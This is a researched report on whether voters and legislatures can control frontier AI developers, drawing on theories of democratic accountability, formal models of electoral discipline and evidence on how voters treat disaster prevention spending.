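# Whether elections and legislatures can hold AI development to account

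## The question and the powers that voters and legislatures hold

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. A general-purpose model can write, program, analyse and plan across many subjects, whereas older systems each did one job. A model that leads this year will be ordinary before long, so a rule that fits one generation of models may not fit the next. Private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build most of these models. Their executives, whom voters did not elect, decide what to train, how to test it and when to release it.

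Voters can influence AI companies only through the politicians they elect, and legislatures only through laws, budgets and inquiries. The question is whether these powers can shape frontier AI before companies build and use it, or mostly let people punish and repeal afterwards. Political scientists have long debated the more general question of whether elections let voters steer governments or only remove them.

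### Whether AI should be under democratic control

One argument for democratic control is about legitimacy, the right to make decisions that bind other people. Lazar and Pascal (2024), in *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?*, apply it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a computational system that matches or beats the median human at any cognitive task. Seth Lazar is a philosopher and Alex Pascal a former adviser in the Biden White House. They reason that in a democracy the people are sovereign and equal, and that AGI could disrupt economies, politics and culture more than any earlier invention. Its arrival is a choice, which a few people at a handful of companies are now making. They call this "self-evidently undemocratic", and argue that even a board of directors with a public-spirited charter cannot represent everyone whose life the technology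 will change. They conclude that guardrails are not enough and that the public should first decide whether it wants AGI at all. They cite human cloning as proof that societies can slow or stop a technology.

The argument relies on the word "self-evidently" where it needs another step. Companies have introduced other inventions that changed nearly everyone's life, such as smartphones, and few people think a vote should have come first. The missing step is most likely about power. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) warns that AI systems and the people who control them may gain unprecedented power. The paper lists the usual justifications for democracy: that democracy makes the use of power legitimate, that it spreads power among moral equals and guards against domination, and that many people may judge better than a few. If frontier AI does give its owners that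 kind of power, the comparison with smartphones fails.

Lazar and Pascal also separate democratic inputs from democratic control. A company that asks the public for its views still sets the agenda and decides where those views count. Once investors have put in tens of billions of dollars, Lazar and Pascal expect financial interests to prevail. Ovadya and colleagues make the distinction more exact with a scale. At level 0 the company (or whichever body holds the authority) decides alone. At level 1 a public process informs the decision, at level 2 its output takes effect unless the company vetoes it, and at level 3 its output is binding. At level 4 certain conditions automatically start a binding process, and at level 5 the democratic system also decides when and how such processes run. Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI experiment gave the public input but not control. A roughly representative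 group of Americans proposed and rated principles for a model to follow, and Anthropic trained a research model on them and used one clause in training a model it deployed. Even at level 5, a company has to agree to give up its power, whereas a statute binds it without its consent.

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, opposes the call for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. He argues that wider participation would meet no real demand for legitimation, duplicate existing governance structures, and use up resources in ways that lead to injustice. He also considers the call morally short-sighted and the wrong kind of response to the injustices that prompted it. His objection is to broad and direct participation, however, and he recommends making the administrative and executive side of government more democratic, which is compatible with a strong role for elected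 legislatures. His point about duplication also depends on existing structures doing their job. He published the paper in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT appeared, and it is in doubt whether those structures can do that job for frontier AI.

A blunter worry is that democracies are not competent to govern AI. An essay from Publix, a German centre for journalism, describes a common objection that democracies move slowly, fall for misinformation and may ignore scientific and technical expertise, and so should not be trusted with the most powerful technology. Its author still favours democratizing AI. *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues, 2025) sorts sceptical arguments into eight "traps" that look plausible but rest on misconceptions, while granting that democratization may have drawbacks. The complaints about speed and expertise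 apply to legislatures as much as to citizens' panels and can be tested against evidence, so they deserve more than a conceptual reply. But even if they are sound, they do not show that companies should be unaccountable.

### What accountability requires

Accountability is a relation in which one party must explain its conduct to another that can reward or punish it. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, calls these parties the actor and the forum. The actor must inform the forum about its conduct and justify it. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens treats the possibility of consequences as essential, even if the forum never imposes them, because without it the actor is only providing information.

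Bovens wrote about public bodies, especially in the European Union, but his test also applies well enough to companies. When a developer voluntarily publishes a safety report, the public learns something, but nobody can compel the developer to answer follow-up questions. This is transparency, which Bovens regards as necessary for accountability but not a substitute for it. A chief executive who must testify before a committee with the power to legislate is much closer to being accountable.

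In a democracy these relations form a chain. Voters delegate power to representatives. In a parliamentary system, the representatives delegate most of it to ministers, who delegate to civil servants. Accountability runs in the opposite direction, from civil servants to ministers, from ministers to parliament, and from parliament to voters at election time. AI developers are outside this chain because nobody delegated public power to them. Legislators can still pass a law that makes them accountable, much as courts can call people to account without having appointed them.

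Elections put pressure on AI developers only indirectly, through politicians who fear losing office. A voter who thinks a company is reckless cannot vote out its chief executive, but can vote against a politician who failed to restrain it. That politician's defeat hurts the company only if the successor acts differently.

Bovens also distinguishes accountability from control. Accountability means that an actor answers for what it has already done. Control is wider and includes orders, financial incentives and laws that direct conduct in advance. In this report, before-the-fact control means rules or decisions that bind developers before a model is trained, used internally or released. An after-the-fact veto is limited to removing officials, repealing policies or punishing firms once the results are visible.

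### The powers by when they act

Legislatures and voters hold a fair number of powers between them, and the powers differ most in their timing.

| When it acts | Power | What it could look like for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Statute | A law obliges developers to test every new model for dangerous biological knowledge before release |
| Before | Licence | A developer needs an agency's permission to train a model above a set amount of computing power |
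| Before | Budget | A legislature pays for public computing so that universities can build models of their own |
| Before | Moratorium | A legislature forbids training beyond a given level of capability for two years |
| During | Reporting duty | A developer must tell a government office within days about a serious safety incident |
| During | Hearing | Senators question a chief executive in public about a planned release |
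| During | Subpoena | A committee compels a company to hand over its internal test results |
| After | Liability | A court orders a developer to compensate people whom its model harmed |
| After | Repeal | A new majority strikes out a law that had shielded developers from lawsuits |
| After | Electoral defeat | Voters unseat a senator who blocked a safety bill |

Lawmakers who want to apply controls in advance have to specify whether they mean before a model is trained, before it is used internally, or before it is released. Companies often use a model internally for a while before releasing it, so a rule that applies only at release comes too late for anything that goes wrong inside the company, such as the theft of the model or an accident during its internal use.

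The powers in the middle of the table stop nothing by themselves. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models. Senators could question him about the idea, but the hearing left every developer as free as before. Hearings and reports supply information, and the information is worth having if someone can then use one of the other powers. (The statutes that American legislatures have actually passed lean heavily on reporting.)

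A legislature's power over budgets is strongest where the government pays, but private investors fund most frontier AI. It can still fund an alternative. Lazar and Pascal want a publicly funded counterpart to private research and see a beginning in the National AI Research Resource, a US programme to give researchers access to computing and data. They judge that it would need an order of magnitude more commitment to succeed.

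The distinction between controls that act before harm and those that act after it is also less firm than a table makes it look. A statute passed in response to a disaster caused by one model can constrain the next model before it does harm. Courts impose liability after an injury, but a company that expects to pay damages has a reason to take care beforehand. That incentive works tolerably well when a court can trace the harm to a developer, the developer can afford the damages, and money can repair the harm. A catastrophe could fail all of these conditions. Voters also punish officials after the fact, but the prospect of losing an election might still influence what officials do beforehand.

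### The after-the-fact veto

William Riker, an American political scientist, took the most sceptical view of what elections can do. In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), he attacked the idea that a vote reveals what the people want. His case rests on a puzzle that *Can Populism Be Defended?* (Dowding 2006) illustrates with three committee members and three options. In an AI version, suppose one legislator ranks a licensing law first, a reporting law second and no law last. Another ranks reporting first, then no law, then licensing. The third ranks no law first, then licensing, then reporting. Licensing beats reporting, reporting beats no law, and no law beats licensing, each by two votes to one. Whatever the committee adopts, a majority would have preferred something else, and the chair can decide the result by choosing the order of the votes.

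The economist Kenneth Arrow had generalised the problem, showing that with three or more options, no way of combining people's rankings can meet a few mild conditions of fairness and always give a consistent result, unless one person dictates it. Riker added that politicians exploit this. In one of his examples, opponents of a 1956 school-funding bill in the House of Representatives voted for an amendment they did not support, which would have denied the money to segregated schools, because they correctly expected it to make the whole bill fail.

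In Riker's view, voters are still left with the power to remove officials who do badly. They can use it without agreeing on any policy, and officials who know this have a reason to behave. Riker acknowledged the limits of this power, calling it "an intermittent, sometimes random, even perverse, popular veto". The political scientist John Mueller quoted the phrase in a 1999 book, and the blogger DBx (2021) repeated Mueller's quotation in *Quotation of the Day*.

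Dowding argues that officials still have a reason to behave well even if election results are arbitrary in Riker's sense, because arbitrary does not mean random. The incentive exists as long as bad officials lose more often than good ones. Gerry Mackie, who attacks Riker at book length in *Democracy Defended* (2003), rejects the scepticism itself. He accuses Riker of sliding from "we sometimes cannot tell whether a vote was manipulated" to "we never can", and he argues that people in practice rank options in similar ways, which makes the puzzle less troubling. Dowding finds Mackie more convincing on Riker's historical claims than on the theory. This dispute matters less for AI than one might expect. Even if Mackie is right, a general election combines AI with prices, immigration and everything else, so the result is poor evidence of what voters want done about AI.

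The French political theorist Bernard Manin gives the veto a larger role in *The Principles of Representative Government* (1997). Representative governments, he notes, have refused to permanently adopt either binding instructions from voters or the right to recall a representative at any moment. Without them, a candidate who promises a policy is free to drop it after winning. Manin writes that "negation is more powerful than affirmation", because voters can end a policy by voting out the people who pursue it but cannot bring one about by electing the people who propose it.

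Manin thinks voters have some control over a government even when all they can do is vote it out. He imagines a government that falls because unemployment rose. Its successors promised full employment, but once in office they drop the promise and fight crime instead, hoping that voters will care more about crime by the next election. In his view voters still have some control over the new government, because its survival depends on guessing their future judgement correctly. This control works through anticipation, since a representative who wants another term has to consider how each decision will look in hindsight on election day. Manin therefore recommends retrospective voting, which means voting for or against those in office according to how things went under them. If voters looked only at programmes for the future, those in power could do as they liked for years and write an attractive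 programme at the end.

The arrangement leaves the initiative with politicians, who may adopt a policy that voters dislike if they expect voters to like its results. Manin's example is a government that raises taxes in a slump to cut its deficit, expecting interest rates to fall and firms to start hiring before the next election. By the same reasoning, a legislature could impose licences on AI developers while most voters were indifferent, or could leave developers alone and hope for growth. Voters do not have to predict what a policy will do, because at least some of its consequences have appeared by the time they vote.

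AI strains the theory most on that last advantage. Voters cannot take into account a harm that surfaces after the election, and their verdict cannot remedy a harm that nobody can undo. Manin also requires that voters be able to tell who is responsible, and he worries about coalition governments whose members blame each other. The United States has a similar problem, because the House, the Senate, the president, federal agencies and the fifty states could each have acted on AI, and each can blame the others.

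Riker and Manin would read the same evidence differently. Riker would look for politicians who lost office over AI. On Manin's account, the voters' veto could work even if they never used it, because a legislator who votes for a safety law out of fear of the next election is already under their control. A shortage of defeated politicians would therefore not show that elections have no influence on AI, because politicians might still expect voters to punish them. Formal models of voting try to state when that expectation is strong enough to change what politicians do.

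### Five difficulties

There are five main reasons to doubt that politicians will expect voters to judge them on AI. First, voters look backward, so a politician who prevents a disaster may get no credit for it. Second, AI may have low salience, meaning that it has little effect on how people vote, whatever they think about it, and politicians can safely ignore opinions that don't affect votes. Third, electoral cycles are long. US federal politicians face election every two, four or six years, and developers can release several generations of models in that time. Fourth, technical opacity, the difficulty outsiders have in seeing or understanding what developers are building and what it can do, may keep voters and legislators from knowing that there is anything to judge. Fifth, technology tends to change faster than the law that governs it, which is known as the pacing problem, so even a willing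 and well-informed legislature could end up regulating the models of two years ago.

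## Formal models of how elections discipline politicians

Economists and political scientists have used formal models to try to work out when the threat of losing an election changes what a politician does. They write down what politicians and voters want and what each can see, then derive how both would behave if they pursued those aims sensibly. These models can show what has to be true for the threat to work, but they cannot predict how voters will treat AI.

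### A bar for re-election

Robert Barro built the first influential model in *The Control of Politicians* (1973), which assumes that all voters want the same amount of public spending and that the officeholder gains by spending more. For example, overpaid contractors might return part of the money as campaign contributions or the promise of a job. Without elections, the officeholder would overspend, so voters set a ceiling and re-elect the officeholder only if spending stays under it.

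The officeholder can take as much as possible this term and lose the office, or hold back and collect the salary and side income of another term. Holding back is worthwhile if the income given up now is smaller than the discounted value of staying on. Voters do best to set the ceiling for re-election just high enough that the officeholder prefers to stay. If they set it any lower, the officeholder gives up on re-election and takes as much as possible. Some overspending can therefore persist even when voters agree and see all of it.

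Longer terms make this worse, because the punishment comes later. If an officeholder discounts the future by 5 per cent a year and earns a salary equal to what they could earn elsewhere, Barro's formula implies that voters have to tolerate about 10 per cent of the maximum side income when terms last two years, as in the US House of Representatives, and about 26 per cent when they last six, as in the Senate. An officeholder who is about to retire takes the maximum, since voters can no longer threaten to vote them out. Barro suggests that political parties may partly restrain retiring officeholders by rewarding good conduct with later appointments.

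*Incumbent performance and electoral control* (Ferejohn 1986) drops the assumption that voters can see what the officeholder does. Voters in this model see only how well they are faring, which depends on the officeholder's effort and on luck. Similarly, a year without AI accidents may result from careful oversight or from luck, and most people could not tell which.

In Ferejohn's model, the incumbent observes the circumstances, θ, and then chooses an effort, *a*. Voters receive *a*θ and re-elect the incumbent if it reaches a bar, *K*, which requires an effort of *K*/θ. In good times this takes little effort, and the incumbent does just enough to be re-elected. In bad times the required effort would outweigh the value of office, so the incumbent does nothing and accepts defeat. A bar that is too low lets incumbents get by with little effort, and one that is too high makes them give up more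 often. In the simplest version, where θ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 and the burden on the incumbent rises in proportion to effort, incumbents facing the best constant bar give up half the time. A more valuable office allows voters to demand more, up to a point, but incumbents still give up just as often.

Gieczewski and Li (2023), in a comment also titled *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, found a flaw in the original solution. Voters can do better by relaxing their standard over time than by keeping it constant, because the politician then puts in more effort early on. This is probably because the prospect of an easier standard later makes the office more worth keeping now.

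Ferejohn also finds that voters have less control in a two-party system. A party that loses office gets it back as soon as the other party fails, so it loses less from defeat than one small party among many would. Voters can compensate by holding the candidate responsible instead of the party, and by never re-electing anyone who governed in a bad period.

Disagreement among voters weakens their control over the incumbent more. If each voter looks only at their own share of the benefits, the incumbent needs to satisfy only the majority that demands least. Voters outside that majority lower their demands to get into it, and the others do the same, until nobody demands anything and the incumbent does nothing. Voters regain control if they all judge by a common standard, such as the state of the national economy. AI could push voters towards a common standard or towards judging by their own interests.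 A risk of catastrophe falls on everyone, which suits a common standard. Lost jobs and new data centres affect particular groups, and a politician can compensate some of these and ignore the rest.

### Choosing better politicians

The politicians in Ferejohn's model are all alike, so voters lose nothing by replacing an incumbent, and their threat to do so is believable. In *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians* (1999), the political scientist James Fearon models politicians who differ in ability or in how far they share the voters' aims. Voters in this selection model treat an incumbent's record as evidence of what kind of politician they have, and keep the incumbent if they expect the challenger to govern worse.

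Sanctioning and selection can conflict. Suppose that a governor whom nearly everyone considers able and honest neglects a warning about an AI system, which then shuts down a hospital network. The challenger is plainly worse, so voters can punish the neglect only by electing the worse candidate. Sensible voters choose whoever they expect to govern better over the next four years, so they keep the governor. Even a small difference in quality between the candidates may be enough to make them forgive the neglect. The governor can foresee this and has less reason to heed the next warning. Voters would be better protected if they could commit in advance to punishing neglect, but they have no way to do so.

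The two can also support each other, since a politician who wants to look able and public-spirited has a reason to behave that way. How much this helps depends on what voters take as a sign of quality. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole's *The Politician and the Judge* analyses pandering, in which an official knowingly makes a popular but wrong decision because voters would read the right one as a sign of bad judgement or bad values. It compares such an official with a referendum and with a "judge", an official who never faces re-election. The judge does best when the public knows little about the right choice, when learning more is difficult, and when results are slow to show. The first two conditions fit frontier AI well, and the third fits some of its harms. This is an argument for leaving technical decisions to an independent agency, although elected legislators would still have to create it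 and give it powers.

If voters use elections to select good politicians, a disaster also serves partly as a test of the incumbent. Scott Ashworth, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Amanda Friedenberg argue in *Learning about Voter Rationality* that an event outside an incumbent's control can change the incumbent's vote even when voters are rational and blame nobody for the event, because it gives them information they would not otherwise have had. A flood shows whether the city kept its drains clear, and an AI-enabled cyberattack could show whether a government had prepared for one. Voters who learn from the attack can then elect someone more careful.

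### An illustrative example

The numbers in this example are invented. A governor can require developers to test their models before release. The requirement has a political cost, *c*, which includes lost donations and complaints from companies. The chance of a serious harm is *q0* without the precaution and *q1* with it. A share *v* of the harm becomes visible before the next vote, and *s*, which runs from 0 to 1, is how far voters act on what they see and blame the governor for it. The office is worth *R* to the governor, in the same units as *c*. A governor who cares only about keeping the office takes the precaution only if

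*s* × *v* × (*q0* − *q1*) × *R* > *c*

The left side is the expected loss the governor avoids by taking the precaution. Suppose *q0* is 0.10, *q1* is 0.02, *R* is 100 and *c* is 5.

| Situation | *s* | *v* | Left side | Does the governor act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters see all the harm and act on it fully | 1 | 1 | 8 | Yes |
| A quarter of the harm shows before the vote | 1 | 0.25 | 2 | No |
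| Voters see everything but act on it only by half | 0.5 | 1 | 4 | No |
| Both weaknesses together | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | No |

With these numbers, the governor acts only if *s* times *v* is more than 0.625. The threat can fail even if neither is very low. If voters see three quarters of the harm and act on it at 80 per cent strength, the product is 0.6 and the governor does nothing.

The five difficulties lower different terms:

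- **No credit for prevention** leaves the governor with only the gap between *q0* and *q1* as a reward. For a rare harm the gap is small even if the precaution works perfectly. A governor who skips the precaution here still has a 90 per cent chance that nothing happens.
- **Low salience** lowers *s*. Divided responsibility among the branches and levels of government does too.
- **Long electoral cycles** lower the present value of *R*, as in Barro's model. Their effect on *v* is less clear, because a longer term also leaves more time for a harm to surface before the vote.
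- **Technical opacity** lowers *v*, and it can lower *s* if voters see the harm but cannot connect it to a decision. It may also lead the governor to underestimate *q0*.
- **The pacing problem** narrows the gap between *q0* and *q1*, because a test designed for older models catches less in newer ones.

The inequality does not include the size of the harm. Voters can take the office away only once, so the heaviest penalty is the same whether the harm affects a thousand people or a million. A larger harm may be more visible and anger more voters, which would raise *s* and *v*, but neither can go above 1.

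The example also overstates most politicians' influence, since the governor can impose the precaution alone. A member of the House of Representatives has one vote in 435 and hardly changes the chance of harm.

For a catastrophe after which no election matters, *v* is zero because voters never get to act on what they saw. The left side is therefore zero no matter how great the risk is or how attentive voters were beforehand, and the politician is in the position of Barro's officeholder in a final term. Ferejohn points out that a final term can also remove discipline in earlier terms. Voters will not elect politicians they cannot discipline in the coming term, so a politician who expects to lose misbehaves in the term before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first term. This requires everyone to know which term is the last. If the date of the catastrophe is unknown, ordinary electoral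 discipline stays mostly intact, but voters cannot punish politicians for allowing the catastrophe itself.

The governor might still act, because such a catastrophe would end their time in office and perhaps their life. But a dictator would have the same reason to act, and voters cannot strengthen it.

### Why voters might distrust prevention

Voters could get around this problem by judging politicians on the precautions they take instead of the harm that occurs. They can see whether a governor signed a testing law well before they can see whether it prevented anything. If voters rewarded governors for signing such laws, governors would have a reason to act even against a catastrophe after which voters could not punish them.

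In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) give a reason why rational voters may withhold that reward. Their model is about natural disasters and climate change, where prevention costs money now and brings benefits over time. Voters do not know politicians' motives. In the outcome they describe, voters are certain that incumbents spend less on prevention than is good for voters, yet re-elect them at very high rates and would punish an incumbent who spent more.

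Voting against a politician who spends heavily on disaster prevention makes sense if voters can infer something about motives from the spending. Suppose that some politicians like building flood barriers because the contractors fund their campaigns. A voter who sees an unusually expensive barrier cannot tell whether the danger is great or the politician is corrupt. If corruption is more likely, the voter has good reason to vote against the politician, and honest politicians learn to spend little.

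AI regulation is open to the same suspicion. A licensing law could protect the public, or it could protect large developers from smaller competitors who cannot afford the paperwork. Voters who cannot judge the technical case may see enthusiasm for licensing as a sign that a politician works for the large companies. If this suspicion adds 4 percentage points to the governor's chance of losing office in the example, then with *R* at 100, the governor's expected loss from taking the precaution rises from 5 to 9. The governor then rejects the precaution even if voters see all the harm and act on it fully.

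Gailmard and Patty show that this kind of distrust can be rational, but not how common it is. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* reports strong public support for prevention and for candidates who pursue it. Distrust should also be weaker for some AI laws than for others, because voters will find it hard to believe that a bill is a favour to the largest developers if those developers openly fight it.

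### One vote for many issues

Even voters who trust the precaution have only one vote to cast on all of a candidate's positions. Besley and Coate (2008), in *Issue Unbundling via Citizens' Initiatives*, argue that policy on a single issue can therefore end up far from what most people want. Suppose that 70 out of 100 voters favour a licensing law for AI, but 95 of the 100 choose between candidates on prices and immigration. Of the five who vote on AI, four work in the industry and oppose the law. A candidate who opposes it gains four votes and loses one, even though 70 voters favour it. Ferejohn's bar has the same weakness when voters judge a government's performance as a whole, because a strong economy can be enough to clear it whatever happened on AI.

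Organised industries benefit most when voters have little reason to study policy. *Democracy, Accountability, and Representation* (Przeworski, Stokes and Manin, 1999) gives the example of US sugar subsidies, which cost each person about $5.75 a year and were worth about $1.5 billion to the industry. Finding out about the policy would cost a voter more than the policy did. The 61 senators who supported a sugar price subsidy had received an average of $13,473 from the industry's political action committee, against $1,461 for the 35 who opposed it. The gap does not prove that the money bought votes, because an industry also gives to politicians who already agree with it. A serious AI harm could cost a voter far more than $5.75, which gives voters more reason to pay attention. But a single vote almost never decides an election, so a voter still gains little by studying AI policy before voting.

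Besley and Coate's remedy is the citizens' initiative, which lets citizens put a proposed law directly on the ballot. In the example above, the same 100 people would pass the licensing law by 70 votes to 30. Initiatives also overcome the limit Manin described, that voters can end a policy but cannot bring one about. An initiative can create a before-the-fact control even if no politician fears defeat.

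Besley and Coate add important caveats, and AI raises others. About half of the US states allow initiatives of some kind, but there is no national equivalent, and Congress could override a state's AI law whether legislators or voters had passed it. Voters would also have to judge a technical text during a campaign in which companies can spend heavily. They can judge something visible, such as the data centres that were the subject of local ballot measures in 2026, much more easily than a rule about how a company uses an unreleased model internally.

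### Opinions that voters might come to hold

Today's polls are the wrong source for *s*, because politicians have to face the voters of the next election, who may by then care about things they now ignore. David Mayhew, in *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974), explained much of what members of Congress do by assuming that they care only about re-election. R. Douglas Arnold, in *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990), showed how such members can be responsive even to people who are paying no attention. Before voting on an obscure bill, a legislator asks what constituents would think if its effects became obvious and a challenger told them who was responsible.

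This is the strongest reply to the worry about low salience. Suppose that polls suggest an *s* of 0.5, but the governor in the example expects it to rise to 0.9 if an AI system does serious harm. The governor's decision depends on the 0.9, because voters have something to punish only if the harm occurs. With full visibility, the left side is then 7.2, and the governor takes the precaution even though most voters are still focused on other issues.

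Ferejohn credits the political scientist V. O. Key with the argument that when voters judge politicians by results, politicians have a reason to use their initiative if something unexpected happens between elections. Przeworski and colleagues point out that this can include breaking a campaign promise. For example, a president who had promised to leave AI companies alone could see alarming test results after taking office, impose controls, and hope that voters would eventually approve.

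For legislators to anticipate voters' reactions to the effects of AI, voters must be able to hold them responsible for those effects. Arnold argues that voters can do this only if they notice an effect, can connect it to something the government did, and can connect the legislator to that action. Voters might notice a wave of AI-assisted fraud. They would have more trouble connecting it to the government, because the cause would often be a law that Congress did not pass, and voters find an omission harder to identify than an act. Connecting it to a particular legislator would be harder still if the bill died in committee and most members never voted on it. A recorded vote on a specific safety law would give legislators a strong reason to consider how voters might later react, but that also gives nervous party leaders a reason to avoid holding one.

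Voters also need someone to tell them what politicians have done. Przeworski and colleagues note that opposition parties have an interest in doing this at no charge to the public. On AI, opposition parties are useful in this way only as long as the parties differ on the issue. If both parties had blocked the same bill, neither could easily use it against the other, and journalists, campaign groups or challengers within a party would have to inform voters instead.

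Legislators must also expect opinion to turn in favour of controls, and they could reasonably expect the opposite. If a developer moves its offices to another state after a new law passes, voters hear about it within months and know whom to blame, but nobody can point to the accident that the law prevented. A legislator who thinks carefully about future voters may therefore fear passing a rule more than failing to pass one. A serious accident that killed few or no people would probably shift this balance, because it would make the danger believable while leaving time to legislate.

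Finally, voters would have to care whether a rule existed. Mayhew observed that members of Congress often earn credit for taking a position, whether or not anything comes of it. If something goes wrong, a member who has co-sponsored an AI safety bill and spoken sternly at a hearing can cite both in their defense. Getting the bill passed takes far more work and may add little to that defense. If voters accept the defense, members who anticipate voters' reactions will produce many bills but few binding rules.

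Politicians in their final term do not face re-election, and Barro's treatment of them suggests a way to look for evidence that legislators anticipate voters' reactions. If legislators regulate AI because they fear future voters, those about to retire should be less willing to do so than similar colleagues who are running again. However, retirement also frees legislators from donors who oppose regulation, so the comparison would not isolate the effect of voters.

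## Evidence from past elections on what voters punish and reward

The formal models do not establish how voters treat a politician who takes precautions. The best evidence from real elections comes from natural disasters, because governments spend money on precautions such as flood defences beforehand and on help for victims afterwards. Researchers can compare how each kind of spending affects the vote.

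### Relief, preparedness and presidential elections

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) matched US county results from the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with county records of federal spending and natural disaster damage. They sorted federal programmes into relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood control and contingency planning for hurricanes. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, while disasters caused about $16.5 billion in damage a year.

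Healy and Malhotra looked at how each county changed from one election to the next, because a county on the Gulf coast differs from one in Iowa in much more than its disaster spending. They removed any swing common to the whole country and controlled for the damage each county had suffered and how it had voted in the previous election. They measured spending per person over the three years before each election on a logarithmic scale, so their estimates reflect roughly the proportional increase in spending.

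The table gives their main estimates. Each is the percentage-point change in the vote share of the president's party for a one-unit rise on that scale. For larger sums, a one-unit rise means spending a little under three times as much. The standard error measures how uncertain an estimate is, and an effect smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

| What rose in the county | Effect on the vote | Standard error |
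|---|---|---|
| Relief spending | +0.454 | 0.133 |
| Preparedness spending | −0.136 | 0.104 |
| Disaster damage | −0.062 | 0.075 |
| Relief paid directly to people and businesses | +0.522 | 0.129 |
| Relief spent collectively, for example on clearing debris | −0.051 | 0.160 |

The last two rows come from a separate calculation that splits relief by type.

Raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person increases the vote share of the president's party there by about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. The study found no detectable gain from preparedness spending, and its margin of error is small enough to rule out a gain even a fifth as large as the gain from relief on the same scale.

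Damage itself made little measurable difference to the vote. On these estimates, an incumbent who let a flood happen and then paid the victims generously could do better than one who prevented it. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, however, the federal government delivered more than $94.8 billion in relief to the Gulf Coast, and the president's party still lost heavily in 2006 and 2008. Those losses had other causes too, but Healy and Malhotra suspect that voters remembered the early coverage of a bungled rescue more than the money that followed.

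They also tested several explanations for the missing reward. Voters failed to reward even projects that began and ended within one presidential term, so the reason does not seem to be that a later administration finished the work. They also failed to reward larger projects, which should have been easier to notice. The best-supported explanation was that voters like money paid to them directly. Voters rewarded only that kind of relief, and just 0.4 per cent of preparedness spending went to individuals, too little to show whether voters would reward it. If the same pattern holds for AI, a politician would gain more from sending cheques to workers displaced by AI than from anything done for the public as a whole.

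The study has two main limits. First, governments choose where the money goes. A county that had given the president's party one percentage point more of its vote received about 1.8 per cent more relief. Healy and Malhotra adjust for past votes, but an adjustment is weaker than an experiment. Second, their method removes every nationwide swing, including any credit that voters across the country give a president for a national policy. It can only detect whether counties that got more money responded more. A federal law on AI testing would apply everywhere at once, so this method would miss even a large reward from voters.

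### How they reach fifteen dollars

Voters' failure to reward preparedness matters only if preparedness prevents damage, so Healy and Malhotra estimated how much it prevents. They related the damage in each county to preparedness spending there over the previous two election cycles, and found that 1 per cent more spending reduced damage in the current cycle by 0.105 per cent.

Damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle (the three years before an election), so a 0.105 per cent reduction is worth about $49.4 million. Preparedness spending over two cycles averaged $670 million, so 1 per cent more costs $6.7 million. Dividing $49.4 million by $6.7 million gives $7.37 of avoided damage per dollar in a single cycle.

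A levee keeps working after that, but it wears out, and later savings are worth less than immediate ones. Healy and Malhotra assume 6 per cent depreciation and 4 per cent interest a year, which makes each cycle's savings worth about two thirds of the previous cycle's. The savings from all future cycles add up to about $15, roughly double the $7.37.

This well-known figure is imprecise. The standard error on the 0.105 is 0.042, which on the same assumptions gives a range of roughly $3 to $27. The figure is also an average over past projects, and governments probably did the most urgent ones first, so the next dollar would save less. 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a short policy brief, gives expert estimates of $4 to $15. Preparedness is a good investment even at the bottom of these ranges. Healy and Malhotra calculate that spending one extra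 dollar per American, about $291 million in total, would have left the public about $4 billion better off.

### Whether voters want prevention

Healy and Malhotra concluded that voters "seem interested only in the cure". Their critics reply that election results cannot show this. A voter may value prevention but not reward it because they don't know who provided it, or because, as in Gailmard and Patty's model, they doubt that the politician's motives are honest.

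Most people say they prefer disaster prevention to relief when researchers ask them directly. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, by Martin Gilens, Tali Mendelberg and Nicholas Short, uses a survey of 2,932 American adults from 2021 and a follow-up from 2023. When asked which the government should put first, 69 per cent chose prevention and 20 per cent chose relief. The preference held when respondents were given arguments for relief, and also among Republicans and people with little trust in government. The argument that officials might waste or steal money meant for prevention had fairly little effect, which is evidence against distrust of motives as the main explanation.

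The survey also tested whether people would act on this preference. Respondents imagined a governor running for re-election who had either raised taxes and cut other spending to fund more prevention or relief, or had declined to do so. Spending more on prevention helped the governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. The share who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 for relief.

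This is nearly the opposite of what Healy and Malhotra found, but both results can be true. Survey respondents were told exactly what the governor had done and little else, whereas real voters seldom hear about a levee that holds, and they choose between candidates on many issues at once. The experiment therefore shows how voters might behave if they knew about a precaution and had it in mind. Healy and Malhotra's estimate suggests that very little of that behaviour remains in an ordinary election.

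Voters in a referendum face a real cost but decide only one question. Gilens and his colleagues found eleven general-election referendums on disaster prevention that state legislatures had put to voters between 1990 and 2022. Voters passed 82 per cent of them, compared with 75 per cent of legislature-referred referendums on all subjects over a similar period. Eleven cases cannot establish that prevention is more popular than other causes, and some of the votes came just after a disaster. But the results are hard to reconcile with the view that voters care only about relief after a disaster. In 2006, the year after Katrina, Californians approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control with 64 per cent of the vote. The measure won majorities in Los Angeles and Orange counties, although most of the spending would not directly protect them.

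Another survey can be read as showing opposition to preparedness or support for it, depending on the benchmark. Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between preparing for disasters and relief. The median person who received no extra information gave 48 per cent to preparedness. Bechtel and Mannino, who set out to explain opposition to preparedness, point out that this is below half. Gilens and his colleagues see the same number as support. Their reading seems better, because by Bechtel and Mannino's count the federal government spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness between 1985 and 2010, so preparedness received around 3 per cent of the combined spending.

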